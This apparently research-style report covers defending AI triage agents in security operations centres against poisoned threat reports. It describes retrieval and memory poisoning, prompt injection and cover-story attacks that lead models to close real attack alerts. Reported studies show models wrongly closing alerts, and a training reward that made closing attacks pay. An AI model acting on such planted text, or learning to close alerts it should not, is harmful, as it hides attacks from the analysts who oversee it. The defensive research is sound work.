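- analysis: 0.03 + 0.85 × 0.03 = 0.0555
- advisory: 0.03 + 0.85 × 2/3 × 0.0555 ≈ 0.0615
- old report: 0.03 + 0.85 × (0.0615 + 1/3 × 0.0555) ≈ 0.0980

With a grace period of 12 months, only the old report loses points for age. It is 10 months past the grace period, so it keeps 90% of its score. For simplicity, the author credibility scores in the table are based on everything by each author in the collection.

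| Document | PageRank | After time decay | Author credibility | Total | Authority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company's old report | 0.098 | 0.088 | 0.059 | 0.147 | 1.00 |
| Government advisory | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.061 | 0.123 | 0.72 |
| Second company's analysis | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0.111 | 0.58 |
| First company's new report | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.059 | 0.089 | 0.33 |
| Officer's post | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.030 | 0.060 | 0.00 |

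Only the company's track record separates its new report from the officer's post. The same report from an honest newcomer would also have scored 0.

Now suppose an analyst asks about the officer's domain, k is 2, and the four most similar documents are all but the old report. The system takes those four and keeps the two with the most authority, the advisory and the analysis. This removes the officer's post, but it also removes the company's new report. If that report had warned that the domain was malicious, the model would never have seen the warning.

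### What the tests found

Jia and colleagues first tested AuthRank on MS MARCO, a large set of questions people typed into Bing, after planting between one and five false documents for each question. For most of these counts, AuthRank raised accuracy by about 10–15 percentage points. The dataset doesn't list authors or dates, so the test couldn't use author credibility or time decay.

They then ran the five questions about well-known hacking groups, each with ten planted passages. The system answered four correctly. When asked which country is behind Cozy Bear, for example, it scored a Wikipedia passage at 0.92 and the highest-scoring false passage at 0.31, and it answered Russia rather than China, the answer in the false passages. In all four, the best honest source scored at least 0.85 and no false passage scored above 0.33. For the fifth question, every retrieved passage was false, the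 highest score was 0.22, and the model declined to answer.

The refusal is more relevant to a new domain than the four correct answers are, because a new domain has no Wikipedia article for the model to rely on. The front-running test also ended in a refusal. The officer's post scored 0.05, and a legitimate document ranked first with a score of 0.21. The model's response cited the low authority of its most relevant documents as the reason it couldn't determine whether the domain had links to attackers.

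"Unknown" is the right answer, but it protects the organisation only if the triage system keeps such alerts open. Many agents would close them, since most of those Tsegai and colleagues tested usually closed an attack alert when their searches found nothing. An agent that treats "unknown" as "no sign of an attack" would close the laptop's alert, just as it would have on the officer's advice. The team has to make "unknown" lead to the verdict "needs review", preferably with a rule outside the model.

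Such a rule adds no burden compared with having no report from the officer, because it puts the laptop's alert back where it would have been without one.

### Limits and suggested remedies

The score that lowered the officer's post in the ranking would also lower an honest first report by an unknown researcher, because author credibility helps only authors already in the collection. Jia and colleagues call this a real drawback in threat intelligence, where the first report on a threat often matters most. They didn't measure how often AuthRank suppresses honest new reports.

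A SOC could reduce it by applying the score only to claims that something is harmless. An unknown author could then still raise suspicion about a domain but not lower it. Attackers could exploit this to raise false alarms, as someone did to MahsaAlert, but a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed attack.

Jia and colleagues also assumed that the attacker doesn't know about AuthRank. An attacker who did know could impersonate a respected author or publish documents that support one another. The inferred links are another weak point, because a false document may appear to have support from an honest one. This happened by accident in the experiments, where the model sometimes linked honest and false documents because the false ones also contained correct facts.

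The researchers suggest two main remedies, which are to give starting authority only to documents by a small set of verified authors and to require agreement from several authors. In the ordinary formula, every document starts with a little authority to pass on, so an attacker's documents can raise one another's scores. Under the first remedy, documents by strangers would have no authority to pass on until a verified author built on them. This would make faked support much less useful, but it would also keep honest newcomers ranked low for longer.

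Requiring several authors to agree helps only if they are different people, and an AI agent can now invent supporters as a side task. Requiring agreement among verified authors would therefore work better than either remedy alone.

The researchers also propose adding information such as an author's social media following or the ending of a site's address. A following is easy to fake, and although a .gov address is much harder to get, few reports about new domains will come from .gov sites.

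### Defences that need honest documents or prior knowledge

AuthRank's competitors make different assumptions, and a new domain breaks most of them.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, which divides retrieved passages into groups and has the model answer from each group separately. A false passage can then corrupt only its own group's answer. RobustRAG combines the answers, for instance by keeping the keywords that appear in many of them. For some questions, the researchers could prove a minimum answer quality that held whatever a limited number of false passages contained. On one set of news questions, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly without an attack and had a guaranteed accuracy of 38% under attack.

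Xiang and colleagues say their main assumption is that useful honest passages outnumber malicious ones. They mostly tested one malicious passage among ten, and argue that an attacker is unlikely to control all the top results of a web search. That is reasonable for a question about the world's highest mountain. But suppose the system retrieves ten passages about the laptop's domain, four from the officer's post and six about other things. Because the six give the model no basis for a verdict on the domain and the four all support "benign", "benign" wins the vote with a minority of the passages.

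No method of voting among retrieved documents can help if the attacker planted all of them. Pathak and Sharma (2026) tested this in *Coverage Is Not Containment* by planting ten documents per question, which filled all ten places in the results. A small Qwen model then repeated the planted claim for 88% of the questions, compared with none when the planted documents were absent.

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) designed *TrustRAG* for cases where false documents outnumber honest ones. It first sorts the retrieved documents into two clusters and discards a cluster whose members are suspiciously alike, on the assumption that an attacker's documents resemble one another. It then has the model write down relevant information from its training, compare this with the remaining documents and choose the more reliable source. *SeCon-RAG* (2025) describes a later defence that also assumes an attacker's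 documents are alike.

TrustRAG worked very well on general-knowledge questions. At the highest poisoning level on one question set, a small Llama model answered 83% correctly with TrustRAG and 11% with RobustRAG. But the same model answered 70% correctly with no documents, so it had plenty of knowledge to compare the documents with. It would have no such knowledge about a domain registered four days ago.

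The clustering step wouldn't reliably catch the officer's post either. When Zhou and colleagues planted a single false document per question, clustering alone left the attacker's answer in place about half the time. They had designed the step to let a lone false document through so that it wouldn't discard honest ones too. The officer's post did supply four similar passages, but an honest report split the same way would also do that.

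*ClaimTrust* is the method most similar to AuthRank, and it also spreads scores through a graph. Qian, Li and Wang (2025) extracted 2,173 claims from 814 political news articles and had a model label pairs of claims as supporting or contradicting. Trusted documents start with a score of 1.0 and the rest with 0.5. Support from high-scoring documents then raises a document's score, and contradiction lowers it.

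ClaimTrust leaves a document at exactly 0.5 if nothing supports or contradicts it. The officer's post would therefore get a neutral score, higher than that of an honest report that someone had disputed. AuthRank would put the same post at the bottom. Jia and colleagues also object that a false claim can gain authority by appearing alongside many true ones, and that an attacker could use contradictions to push down legitimate documents.

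ClaimTrust's results were also modest. With or without ClaimTrust, 1.5% of answers contained the expected text, but a language model's average rating of the answers rose from 0.365 to 0.406 with it.

Li and Chen (2026), in *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, point out that the links in all such graphs show which documents agree, not which are reliable, so a group of false documents can agree perfectly. Their system, TrustPropRAG, starts from people's ratings of a few documents and spreads them along the links. It improved answers on three sets of general questions. But for two of these sets, the researchers had to simulate the documents' sources, and they put true and false documents in separate groups, which made the false ones easier to isolate.

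Ratings can reach a document only if somebody has rated something connected to it. In a SOC, the ratings would naturally come from analysts' corrections of past verdicts. But analysts will rarely look again at an alert closed because of a false report, so they will rarely correct its verdict.

### When a trust weight shuts out honest evidence

Many systems combine similarity and trust in one weighted sum, an approach that Jia and colleagues avoided. In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested such a sum in his own company's open-source memory system for AI agents. The system labels each memory by the channel it came through, so a user's own conversation counts as more trusted than a web page.

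Karunanidhi took 120 questions about users' past conversations and added three false memories for each, about 1.2% of the whole memory. The false memories were ordinary statements, such as the wrong number of playlists on a music service. The system screens everything before storing it. This screening caught 83% of hidden instructions in another test but stopped none of the 360 false memories.

That left the trust weight as the only defence. A memory's rank depended mainly on w_s × similarity + w_t × trust, and trusted memories had 0.7 more trust than untrusted ones. An untrusted memory could therefore outrank a trusted one only if its advantage in similarity was greater than

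0.7 × w_t / w_s.

With the system's original weights (w_t = 0.15 and w_s = 0.60), the threshold is 0.175. The false memories used the wording of the questions and had an advantage of 0.32, so the trust weight made almost no difference. Karunanidhi then raised w_t to 0.35 and lowered w_s to 0.45, which raised the threshold to 0.544.

| What the memory contained | Accuracy with trust ignored | Original weight | Higher weight |
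|---|---|---|---|
| False memories, the only untrusted content | 30.0% | 31.7% | 47.5% |
| False memories and many harmless untrusted ones | 31.7% | not tested | 70.0% |
| True answers labelled untrusted, no false memories | 85.8% | not tested | 4.2% |

The last row shows the drawback of the higher weight, which kept every correct answer out of the results when those answers came through an untrusted channel. The 70.0% is also inflated, because none of the harmless untrusted memories contained an answer, and removing them made the questions easier.

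Karunanidhi concludes that in this kind of sum, any weight large enough to stop a capable attacker will also exclude honest evidence from untrusted sources. The tests used one memory system and one similarity measure, but the arithmetic would apply to similar systems with similarity gaps about as large.

AuthRank's two-step selection has no such weight to set, but it can exclude honest evidence in the same way. The second step considers only authority when choosing among the 2k documents that pass the first, which is why the company's new report was dropped in the five-document example.

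Karunanidhi instead suggests a quota that would limit how many retrieved documents can come from untrusted sources without excluding them all. He hasn't built or tested it. A quota would let an honest newcomer's report reach the model, but it would also let the officer's post through, and that post might still be the only document about the domain. A SOC that used a quota would also need to stop an untrusted document from closing an alert by itself.

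All of this assumes the trust labels are correct. Karunanidhi cites Yedidel Louck's argument that an attacker can get untrusted text relabelled as trusted, for example when an agent summarises it. An analyst's case note that repeats the officer's conclusion would get a trusted label in the same way.

### Screening documents before they enter the collection

It would be simpler to keep false documents out of the collection altogether. Pathak and Sharma studied filters that decide whether to admit documents by looking at the documents and a fixed set of sample questions. They proved a limit on any such filter:

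(share of attacks caught) − (share of honest uploads wrongly flagged) ≤ TV.

The total variation distance (TV) measures how different attack uploads and honest uploads look to the filter. It is 1 if the filter could always tell them apart and 0 if they look the same. If TV is 0, a filter that flags 1% of honest uploads can catch no more than 1% of attacks.

To see how close real uploads come to this limit, the researchers trained a classifier on thousands of examples. When allowed to flag 1% of honest uploads, it caught 4.2% of attacks. This result depends on which honest uploads they included. The classifier distinguished attacks perfectly from ordinary uploads, but did no better than chance at distinguishing them from honest uploads on subjects the collection barely covered. The researchers constructed those uploads themselves, and it is unclear how common they are in practice. They matter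 most to a SOC, because any report on a new domain covers a subject missing from the collection.

A stricter filter can make ordinary searches worse. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) describes tests in which no single threshold worked well across collections. On one collection, thresholds that removed most of the false documents also seriously degraded ordinary searches.

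Pathak and Sharma's second detector, which runs after people have used the collection, worked much better. It looks for recent documents that only one question ever retrieves, since a popular new subject should attract many different questions. It caught all 300 attacks in their test while flagging 1% of honest material.

That detector probably wouldn't transfer well to new domains. If only one laptop in the organisation has contacted the domain, only one alert will ever lead to a search for it, and an honest report about the domain would look just as unwanted as the officer's post. The pattern could still be a reason to send the alert to an analyst, but it wouldn't show which kind of report the system had found.

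### Requiring a second source

A team might decide that no report can lower suspicion until a second, independent source confirms it. This rule saves little work because honest sources rarely report on the same threats.

*The CTI Echo Chamber* (Suarez-Roman, Marciori and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13,308 public threat reports from two decades. It measured the overlap between two publishers by dividing the information both had reported about an attacker by all the information either had reported about it. The average overlap was 23.4% among the 30 most prolific publishers and 1.3% among all publishers. Even when two publishers had covered the same attackers, the average fell below 10% once indicators such as domains were counted. For the 100 most-covered attackers, the best single source typically had less than 30% of the available information.

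The true overlap may be somewhat higher. Companies often give the same group different names, and Suarez-Roman and colleagues could match only some of them. A spot check also suggested that their collection held a little over half of the reports that several large publishers issued in 2021. But other evidence also suggests that overlap is low. *A Case-Control Measurement Study of OSINT Source Effectiveness for Critical Infrastructure Defense* (2026) cites an earlier comparison of two leading paid services, which overlapped by only 2.5–4.0%. *TIBlender* (2026) describes a system that collects indicators from social media. Each feed its developers checked lacked 83.0–99.6% of those indicators.

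These figures mostly concern reports that accuse someone. Two honest reports clearing the same new domain must be even rarer, since Liu and colleagues seldom found anything when they searched for information about a flagged domain.

When two sources agree, they may have the same origin. In *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, Galloway, Chang and colleagues traced how security companies share data by submitting harmless test programs to 30 services. Each time a program ran, it contacted a web address that encoded details of the machine it was on, so the researchers could follow copies from one company to the next. Some copies moved on within ten minutes, and others reached new companies weeks later. The researchers warn that apparently separate observations on shared platforms may not be independent. *CortexCTI* (2026) notes the same problem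 with written reports, which can seem to confirm one another when they all repeat one source.

The earlier example had 950 honest exonerating reports and 100 false ones, with a loss of 1 for each review and 100 for each missed attack. If 10% of the honest reports have a second source, the rule lets the system close 95 alerts, which saves 95 reviews. But if an attacker fakes a second source for one of the false reports, the missed attack adds a loss of 100, which is more than the rule saved.

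Requiring a second published report is therefore safe only if the team checks where both reports got their evidence, and the team won't be able to close many alerts this way. Confirmation from the maker of the named software, reached through contact details the team found itself, would be a better second source. The SOC's own records of the laptop's traffic would also be better, and they exist for every alert, even when nobody has written about the domain.

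## Limiting which alerts the model may close

Even a team that checks and ranks its reports will sometimes let a false one through, and the model may then rely on it. If the model can close the laptop's alert, the officer's post may hide an attack. Otherwise, an analyst still sees the alert, however the model classifies it.

A closing policy is a set of fixed rules for which alerts the model may close. It has to run as ordinary software outside the model, because a rule in the prompt is only more text for the model to weigh, as Canale's cover stories showed.

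### What models lost when they worked alone

Canale also tested policies for closing alerts in that simulated company, which has 200 employees, 343 devices, 35 log sources and 26 types of attack. Because the events are synthetic and the simulation is one author's work, the results are better for comparing designs than for predicting what would happen in a real SOC.

Ordinary detection software gives each person, device or service a risk score from 0 to 1. The score rises as suspicious signals accumulate, and the software raises an alert when it reaches about 0.7. The model then reads the alert and, in the simplest design, closes it if the model labels it benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.7.

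Canale counts lost cases, which are detected attacks with no open alert left after triage. In one two-day run, the software detected 39 of 73 attacks.

| Triage | False alarms a day | Detected attacks lost (of 39) |
|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite with a closing policy | 7.3 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 |

Working alone, both models removed about 90% of the false alarms, but they also lost 31–44% of the detected attacks. The closing policy from the cover-story tests allows an alert to be closed only if confidence is at least 0.9 and the risk score is below 0.9. It recovered 6 of the 17 lost attacks and added 4.6 false alarms a day.

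The policy looks better when measured by alerts than by attacks. It kept open 14 of the 31 attack alerts (45%) that flash-lite had wrongly closed, but recovered only 35% of the lost attacks.

### Applying the policy before the model

Canale's complete pipeline gives the model fewer decisions to make. Rare and severe signals, such as a program breaking out of its isolated environment, go straight to analysts, as does any alert with a risk score of 0.9 or more. Gemini 4 reads the rest and can close an alert only if it answers "benign" with a confidence of at least 0.9.

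Over three simulated two-day periods, the detection software found 127 of 209 attacks. Of those, 102 reached analysts regardless of the model's output, and the other 25 reached them only if the model didn't close the alerts. With Gemini 4, all 25 reached analysts, and false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

Canale then fixed the design and generated three new periods. This time Gemini 4 lost four of the 23 attacks whose detection depended on it. Two of the four were of types that Canale had left out when tuning the detection rules. The overall loss was still small, at four of 128 detected attacks, because the policy had kept most detections from depending on the model.

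Canale also replayed the first three periods with parts of the pipeline removed. Without the limits on confidence and risk, Gemini 4 would have lost four attacks in those periods too, though with 2.5 fewer false alarms a day. Bypassing the model for high-risk alerts saved 114 of 596 model calls but changed no outcomes, since the limits already prevented the model from closing those alerts. Better alerts made a much bigger difference. In one period, the same model kept 37% of all attacks with simpler alerts and 67% when the software first combined signals across linked people and machines.

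The confidence limit is the weaker part of the policy because the model generates that number itself. Canale's fine-tuned Qwen models output a confidence of 0.9 for every alert, because all their training examples had that value, so the limit never stopped them from closing one. One model missed 15 of the 25 attacks. Another, which Canale trained for longer, missed none but left 10.2 false alarms a day open. A false report could also raise the model's confidence figure, but the attacker has less influence over a risk score that software calculates from the organisation's own logs.

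### Why several alerts protected an attack

In the first three periods, Gemini 4 closed 109 alerts that contained attack activity but missed no attacks, because each attack had at least one other alert that stayed open.

This happened because the software spreads risk between linked people, devices and services. When a signal of weight w arrives, the risk score r becomes

1 − (1 − r)(1 − w).

Two signals of weight 0.5 about a laptop raise its score from 0 to 0.5 and then to 0.75. The owner's account receives 40% of each weight, which raises its score to 0.36. If the account then produces a signal of weight 0.6, its score rises to about 0.74. The laptop and the account can now each have an alert, and the model would miss the attack only if it closed both.

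Separate alerts also helped against the attacker who wrote cover stories. Gemini 4 twice closed the alert the attacker was targeting, but each attack also had another alert that the attacker couldn't write to.

A false report could get around this protection more easily than a cover story could. A cover story affects only alerts that include the field where the attacker wrote it, but a model can retrieve the officer's post for every alert that mentions the domain. If three alerts about the laptop all depend on the domain, the model could close all three because of the post. For the protection to work, at least one alert has to concern something else, such as an unfamiliar program that started after the connection.

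Merging alerts could also remove the protection. Canale's pipeline opened an average of 4.3 files for analysts per detected attack, which Canale expects a real SOC to merge into incidents. If the model could close a whole incident, one wrong verdict would be enough for the SOC to miss the attack. A safer policy would keep an incident open if it contained any alert the model wasn't allowed to close.

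The simulation probably makes this protection look stronger than it would be in practice. It records every type of log and nearly every link between accounts and machines, and its company of 200 people suffers about 49 attacks a day. Canale also ran the detection software on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, which contained a known exercise by hired attackers. The software found their activity only once within a limit of 100 false alarms a day.

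The risk limit wouldn't protect the laptop's alert either. Canale's software divides a signal's score by 1 + f/10, where f is how many times a day its rule fires. If the rule for newly registered domains fires 90 times a day and gives a score of 0.8, the signal's weight is 0.08. The laptop's risk would stay far below the 0.9 limit unless it did something else suspicious, so this policy would let the model close an alert about the domain.

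### A training reward that favoured closing

A team might hope to train the model to close fewer attacks. Canale tried this with reinforcement learning, in which a model answers many times and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The main part of the reward was:

| Model's decision | Alert is harmless | Alert is an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Close | +1 | −1 |
| Send for review | 0 | +0.5 |

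If the chance of an attack is p, closing earns an average of (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p, and review earns 0.5p. Closing therefore pays whenever

1 − 2p > 0.5p, or p < 0.4.

At a 30% chance of an attack, closing the alert earns an average reward of 0.4, and sending it for review earns 0.15. In the earlier example, where a missed attack was treated as 100 times as bad as a review, closing made sense only when the chance of an attack was below 1%. This reward would give the same threshold if the penalty for closing an attack were 98.5 instead of 1.

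Before reinforcement learning, a small Qwen model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of types it hadn't seen in training. After reinforcement learning, that figure rose to between 43% and 86% across six runs. Canale thinks the reward may explain the rise but couldn't confirm it. Two of the six runs used a penalty of 5, which lowers the threshold to about 15%. One of them wrongly closed 43% of these alerts, compared with 57% in an otherwise identical run, and the other wrongly closed 70%, compared with 68%. One reason for the mixed results may be that the training method scores each answer relative to other answers to the same alert. If each answer is either a closure or a review, a larger penalty doesn't change their relative scores.

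Reinforcement learning can reduce wrongful closures as well as increase them. In a single run that trained on every attack type, it cut them from 27% to 16%. But a team can't assume that its training covers every future attack, so it needs limits that work even when the model has learned to close alerts it shouldn't.

### Outside text may raise suspicion but never lower it

A stricter policy would let text from outside the organisation raise suspicion about an alert but never lower it. The model could then never close an alert because of the officer's post, however convincing the post was.

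One way to enforce this is to run triage twice. In one run, the model sees only the organisation's own evidence. In the other, it also sees outside reports. Software then keeps the more suspicious verdict:

final suspicion = max(suspicion without outside text, suspicion with it).

An attacker can publish as many reports as they like without changing the run that excludes them, so the final result can't fall below that run's verdict.

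| Verdict from the organisation's own evidence | What the outside report claims | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | The domain is harmless | Close |
| Benign | The domain is malicious | Send to an analyst |
| Needs review | The domain is harmless | Send to an analyst |
| Malicious | The domain is harmless | Send to an analyst as malicious |

The organisation's logs show that the laptop connected to a four-day-old domain, with no confirmed reason. The verdict should be "needs review", and the post can't change it.

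This works only if the agent reaches sensible verdicts when run without outside text. An agent that treats an empty search as a sign of safety might close the laptop's alert without any input from the officer. The policy must therefore also require positive evidence for closing an alert, such as a log showing that approved software opened the connection.

The team also has to keep outside claims from entering that run through case notes or through log fields that outsiders fill in. The run can still use fields that the organisation's own sensors write, such as the time of a connection and the program that opened it.

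### Where the rule comes from

The idea dates back to at least 1977, when Kenneth Biba described a security model that sorts data and programs into levels of trustworthiness. A program may not read data from a lower level or write to a higher one, so unreliable data can't corrupt reliable data. Applied strictly, these rules would stop a triage model from reading public reports. A later variant lets a program read less trustworthy data but lowers the program's level when it does.

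Recent designs for AI agents use a similar approach. *SPA* (2026) restates Biba's principle for agents: less trustworthy data shouldn't influence actions that need more reliable inputs. Closing an alert is such an action. Sending one to an analyst is much less dangerous, so the SOC rule can let outside text trigger it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes an agent called FIDES that labels data as trusted or untrusted. Once the model has read untrusted data, ordinary software blocks consequential actions. FIDES stopped every prompt injection attack in a standard set of agent tests when it ran with suitable policies, but practical attacks still worked when the policies were switched off.

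FIDES can remain useful by hiding untrusted text from the main model and having a separate model with no tools extract an answer in a fixed format. This wouldn't solve the SOC's problem by itself, because the separate model could read the officer's post and return "benign", which fits the format but is still the officer's claim. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) makes the general point that untrusted data can distort an agent's judgement even when the agent doesn't mistake it for a command.

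The answer therefore has to keep the post's untrusted label. *Trident* (2026) describes a system that does this, in which free text is untrusted by default and the model that reads it can't upgrade its label. In *APPA* (2026), new data can tighten an agent's permissions but never widen them. Applied to triage, this rule would let a report remove the model's permission to close an alert but never grant it.

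An attacker can often fool a malware detector by adding harmless-looking content to a malicious file. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) explains how to prevent this if the attacker can only increase the features that the detector measures. The detector has to be monotonic, which means that increasing a feature can never make the file look safer. In a SOC, an attacker can likewise add reports but normally can't remove the organisation's own records.

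### Whether anyone has tested it in a SOC

No published study appears to have tested the full rule in a SOC. The closest test, *StateFence* (Dai and Guerra-Manzanares, 2026), added misleading text to simulated security evidence and asked models to rate each alert's severity. Its software labels each piece of evidence by how far it can be trusted, then applies fixed severity rules after the model answers. For example, if trusted records show an administrator account logging in from two places too far apart to travel between in the time between logins, and any evidence shows access to mail or files, the software sets the alert to critical.

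They compared these rules with a filter that removes suspicious text. The table shows how often each model gave the wrong severity in 64 attacked cases.

| Model | No defence | Text filter only | Severity rules only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 53.1% | 73.4% | 17.2% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.4% | 50.0% | 14.1% | 10.9% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 56.3% | 68.8% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 26.6% | 40.6% | 7.8% | 4.7% |

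The filter alone made every model worse, perhaps because it also removed useful context. Limiting which alerts the model could close worked much better than filtering its input. However, the researchers wrote the rules by hand for the kinds of attack in the test, so the rules would probably work less well on unfamiliar attacks. The figures also include alerts that the models would have rated wrongly without any misleading text.

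The rules can both raise and lower an alert's severity. One of them sets certain alerts to high even if the model had rated them critical. Untrusted text can help trigger this rule, so an attacker could sometimes use it to downgrade an alert.

In the design by Tsegai and colleagues, one agent requires stronger evidence for closing an alert, which puts another part of the idea into practice. It corrected 31 wrong proposals and overturned no correct ones. But an agent that reads the officer's post could also be misled by it, so it can't replace a fixed rule.

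Restricting an agent to approved actions isn't enough either. *PocketAgents* (2026) describes defence agents whose proposals must pass software checks, such as whether the action is on an approved list and, in the full design, whether it concerns something in the logs. Closing the laptop's alert could pass both checks, because closing is a normal triage action and the domain is in the logs.

### What the rule costs

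The rule makes little difference for reports by unknown authors. The neutral likelihood ratio suggested earlier already keeps those reports from changing the estimated chance of an attack, so the related alerts would go to analysts anyway.

The drawback of this rule is that it also applies to honest reports that deserve more weight. Suppose all 950 honest exonerating reports in the earlier example came from reputable researchers. The rule would still send all 950 alerts to analysts, who would need 475 hours to review them at half an hour each. The rule would also make corrections less useful. If a false accusation had led to alerts about MahsaAlert's domain, the model couldn't close them based on the operators' public explanation, even though that explanation may well be true.

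The same trade-off occurs in malware detection. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, cite an earlier monotonic detector whose detection rate was about 13% lower because harmless features couldn't count in a file's favour. Their design avoided most of this loss on Android apps, and none of the five kinds of attack they tried evaded it. It is unknown whether a triage system could do as well with threat reports.

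Labels can also spread too far. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) warns of "label explosion", in which nearly everything ends up with every label and the labels stop being useful. If one web search made a whole investigation untrusted, the model could close hardly any alerts. Running triage separately, without outside text, avoids this but requires more model calls.

### Exceptions and expiring suppressions

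Some exceptions are worth having, but an attacker can try to exploit each one. In security design, endorsement means treating a particular piece of untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. For example, a SOC analyst could confirm with a browser extension's maker that a domain belongs to the extension, then endorse that claim while leaving the rest of the report untrusted.

*PerMIT* (2026) describes a similar process for an agent's memory. Untrusted text becomes trusted only after the system displays it and receives explicit confirmation, and the system keeps the untrusted original. The protection then depends on the quality of that confirmation. A second person could also approve important exceptions, but this adds little protection if both people rely on the officer's post, so the second person should check the evidence from the maker or the logs.

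Suppression rules need tighter limits than single closures because they also hide future alerts. In *Kairos* (2026), anything an agent writes inherits the labels of everything it read beforehand. A suppression rule that an agent drafts after reading the officer's post would therefore be labeled untrusted, and software could require a person's approval before activating it.

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), which is about agents that manage computer systems, ties each human approval to one exact action and gives the approval an expiry time. A suppression for the laptop's domain could likewise last 30 days and cover only connections that the named extension makes from the browser. The alert would appear again if a script contacted the domain or if the attacker waited more than 30 days. A suppression with these limits is much safer than the open-ended exclusions that Dhananjeyan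 and U studied.

Expiry helps only if renewing the rule requires a fresh check. A lack of alerts during those 30 days isn't evidence that the domain is safe, because the rule was hiding them. The software should keep the hidden alerts so that an analyst can review them before renewing the rule and reopen them if the original explanation turns out to be false.

Canale's results suggest that broad exceptions are risky even without a false report. The detection software learned which rules fired during normal activity and suppressed them for the people or machines that triggered them. The complete pipeline then detected 113 of 128 attacks of the types present during tuning, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types. The exceptions don't explain the whole gap, since some of the other types involved bulk data theft that the software had no suitable way to detect.

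Ndichu and colleagues found that research still lacks an auditable way to turn triage results into changes to detection rules without creating blind spots that attackers control. Until such a method exists, a model can suggest a suppression, but it shouldn't be able to activate or renew it.

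## Deciding what people should review

When a closing policy keeps the laptop's alert open, an analyst still has to notice that the model was wrong about it. The alert may well include the model's assessment, for example that the domain delivers browser updates and the connection is benign. The best evidence on how analysts respond to a wrong assessment comes from a randomised trial at Microsoft.

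### The Microsoft trial

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional analysts from outside Microsoft each classified 25 emails as malicious or not malicious. The emails came from a set of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. Microsoft's Phishing Triage Agent had judged all 93 correctly, so Bono had to introduce some wrong verdicts. To create a false "not malicious" verdict, Bono took a malicious email, reversed the agent's verdict and attached the reason the agent had given for a similar harmless email.

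Each analyst's 25 emails included one attack with a false "not malicious" verdict and one harmless email with a false "malicious" verdict. Bono divided the analysts into three groups:

- The control group (52 analysts) had no AI help and got the emails in random order.
- The aware group (56) saw the agent's verdicts and could read its reasons. The five emails it called malicious came first.
- The blind group (59) got the emails in the same order as the aware group, but saw no verdicts or reasons and didn't know that an AI had sorted them.

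Bono told the aware group that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Pay depended on speed and accuracy, and spotting a malicious email earned four times as many points as clearing a harmless one.

| Agent's verdict | What Bono measured | Aware group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct "malicious" | Analyst caught the attack | 88% | 82% |
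| False "malicious" | Analyst called a harmless email malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Correct "not malicious" | Analyst cleared the harmless email | 86% | 65% |
| False "not malicious" | Analyst missed the attack | 46% | 17% |

The differences in the first two rows are not statistically significant, but those in the last two are. A "not malicious" verdict made analysts more likely to clear an email whether or not the verdict was right. When the verdict is wrong, an analyst may clear a malicious email, which is the kind of mistake a false exonerating report is meant to cause.

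The 29-point gap in missed attacks may not come entirely from the verdict. Aware analysts always saw the planted attack among the last 20 emails, after the five that the agent had flagged, while control analysts could see it anywhere in the order. Results from the blind group could show how much the order mattered, but Bono's table of errors omits that group. Each analyst also saw only one attack with a false "not malicious" verdict, so the percentages depend on a single judgement per person.

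### Two policies from the same result

Bono concludes that analysts should skip the emails the agent judges non-malicious, as Microsoft's product already lets them do. Bono argues that analysts will mostly agree with the agent, so their review takes time and adds little protection.

Analysts in the trial reviewed every email. Bono calculated that if the aware group had seen only the flagged ones, it would have found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Bono attributes 83% of the gain to skipping unflagged emails and 17% to the agent's verdicts and reasons. Under more pessimistic assumptions, in which the agent caught only 80% of attacks and a fifth of its "malicious" verdicts were wrong, the aware group would still have found 3.1 times as many per minute.

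Assuming the agent caught 80% of attacks, analysts who skipped the rest would have found 70% of all attacks, compared with 79% for the control group. After adjusting for analysts' experience, Bono reports a loss of 4 percentage points that isn't statistically significant. But a trial of this size could easily fail to detect a real loss.

Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. That is no reason to doubt the measurements, and the 46% figure doesn't make the product look good. The policy of having analysts skip these emails is more debatable. If seeing a verdict makes people worse at checking it, a team could hide the verdict and keep the check. Analysts who skip these emails would catch none of the planted attacks, while those who checked them caught 54% when they saw the verdict and 83% when they didn't.

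Whether the check is worth the time depends on how many attacks the agent lets through. Suppose 5% of "not malicious" verdicts are wrong, as Bono told the aware group, and that a review costs 1 and a missed attack costs 100, as before. Reviewing 100 such emails costs 100. Analysts who don't see the verdict would catch an average of about 4.15 of the five attacks, which saves 415. They would also wrongly flag about 33 of the 95 harmless emails, but even if each needed a second review, the check would save more than it costs. Leaving out those second reviews, the check breaks even when about 1.2% of verdicts are wrong if analysts don't see the verdict, and about 1.9% if they do.

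Many SOC staff would probably favour keeping some human review. In *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), practitioners ranked over-reliance on language models as a bigger concern than invented facts, and one argued for tuning models to err towards false positives.

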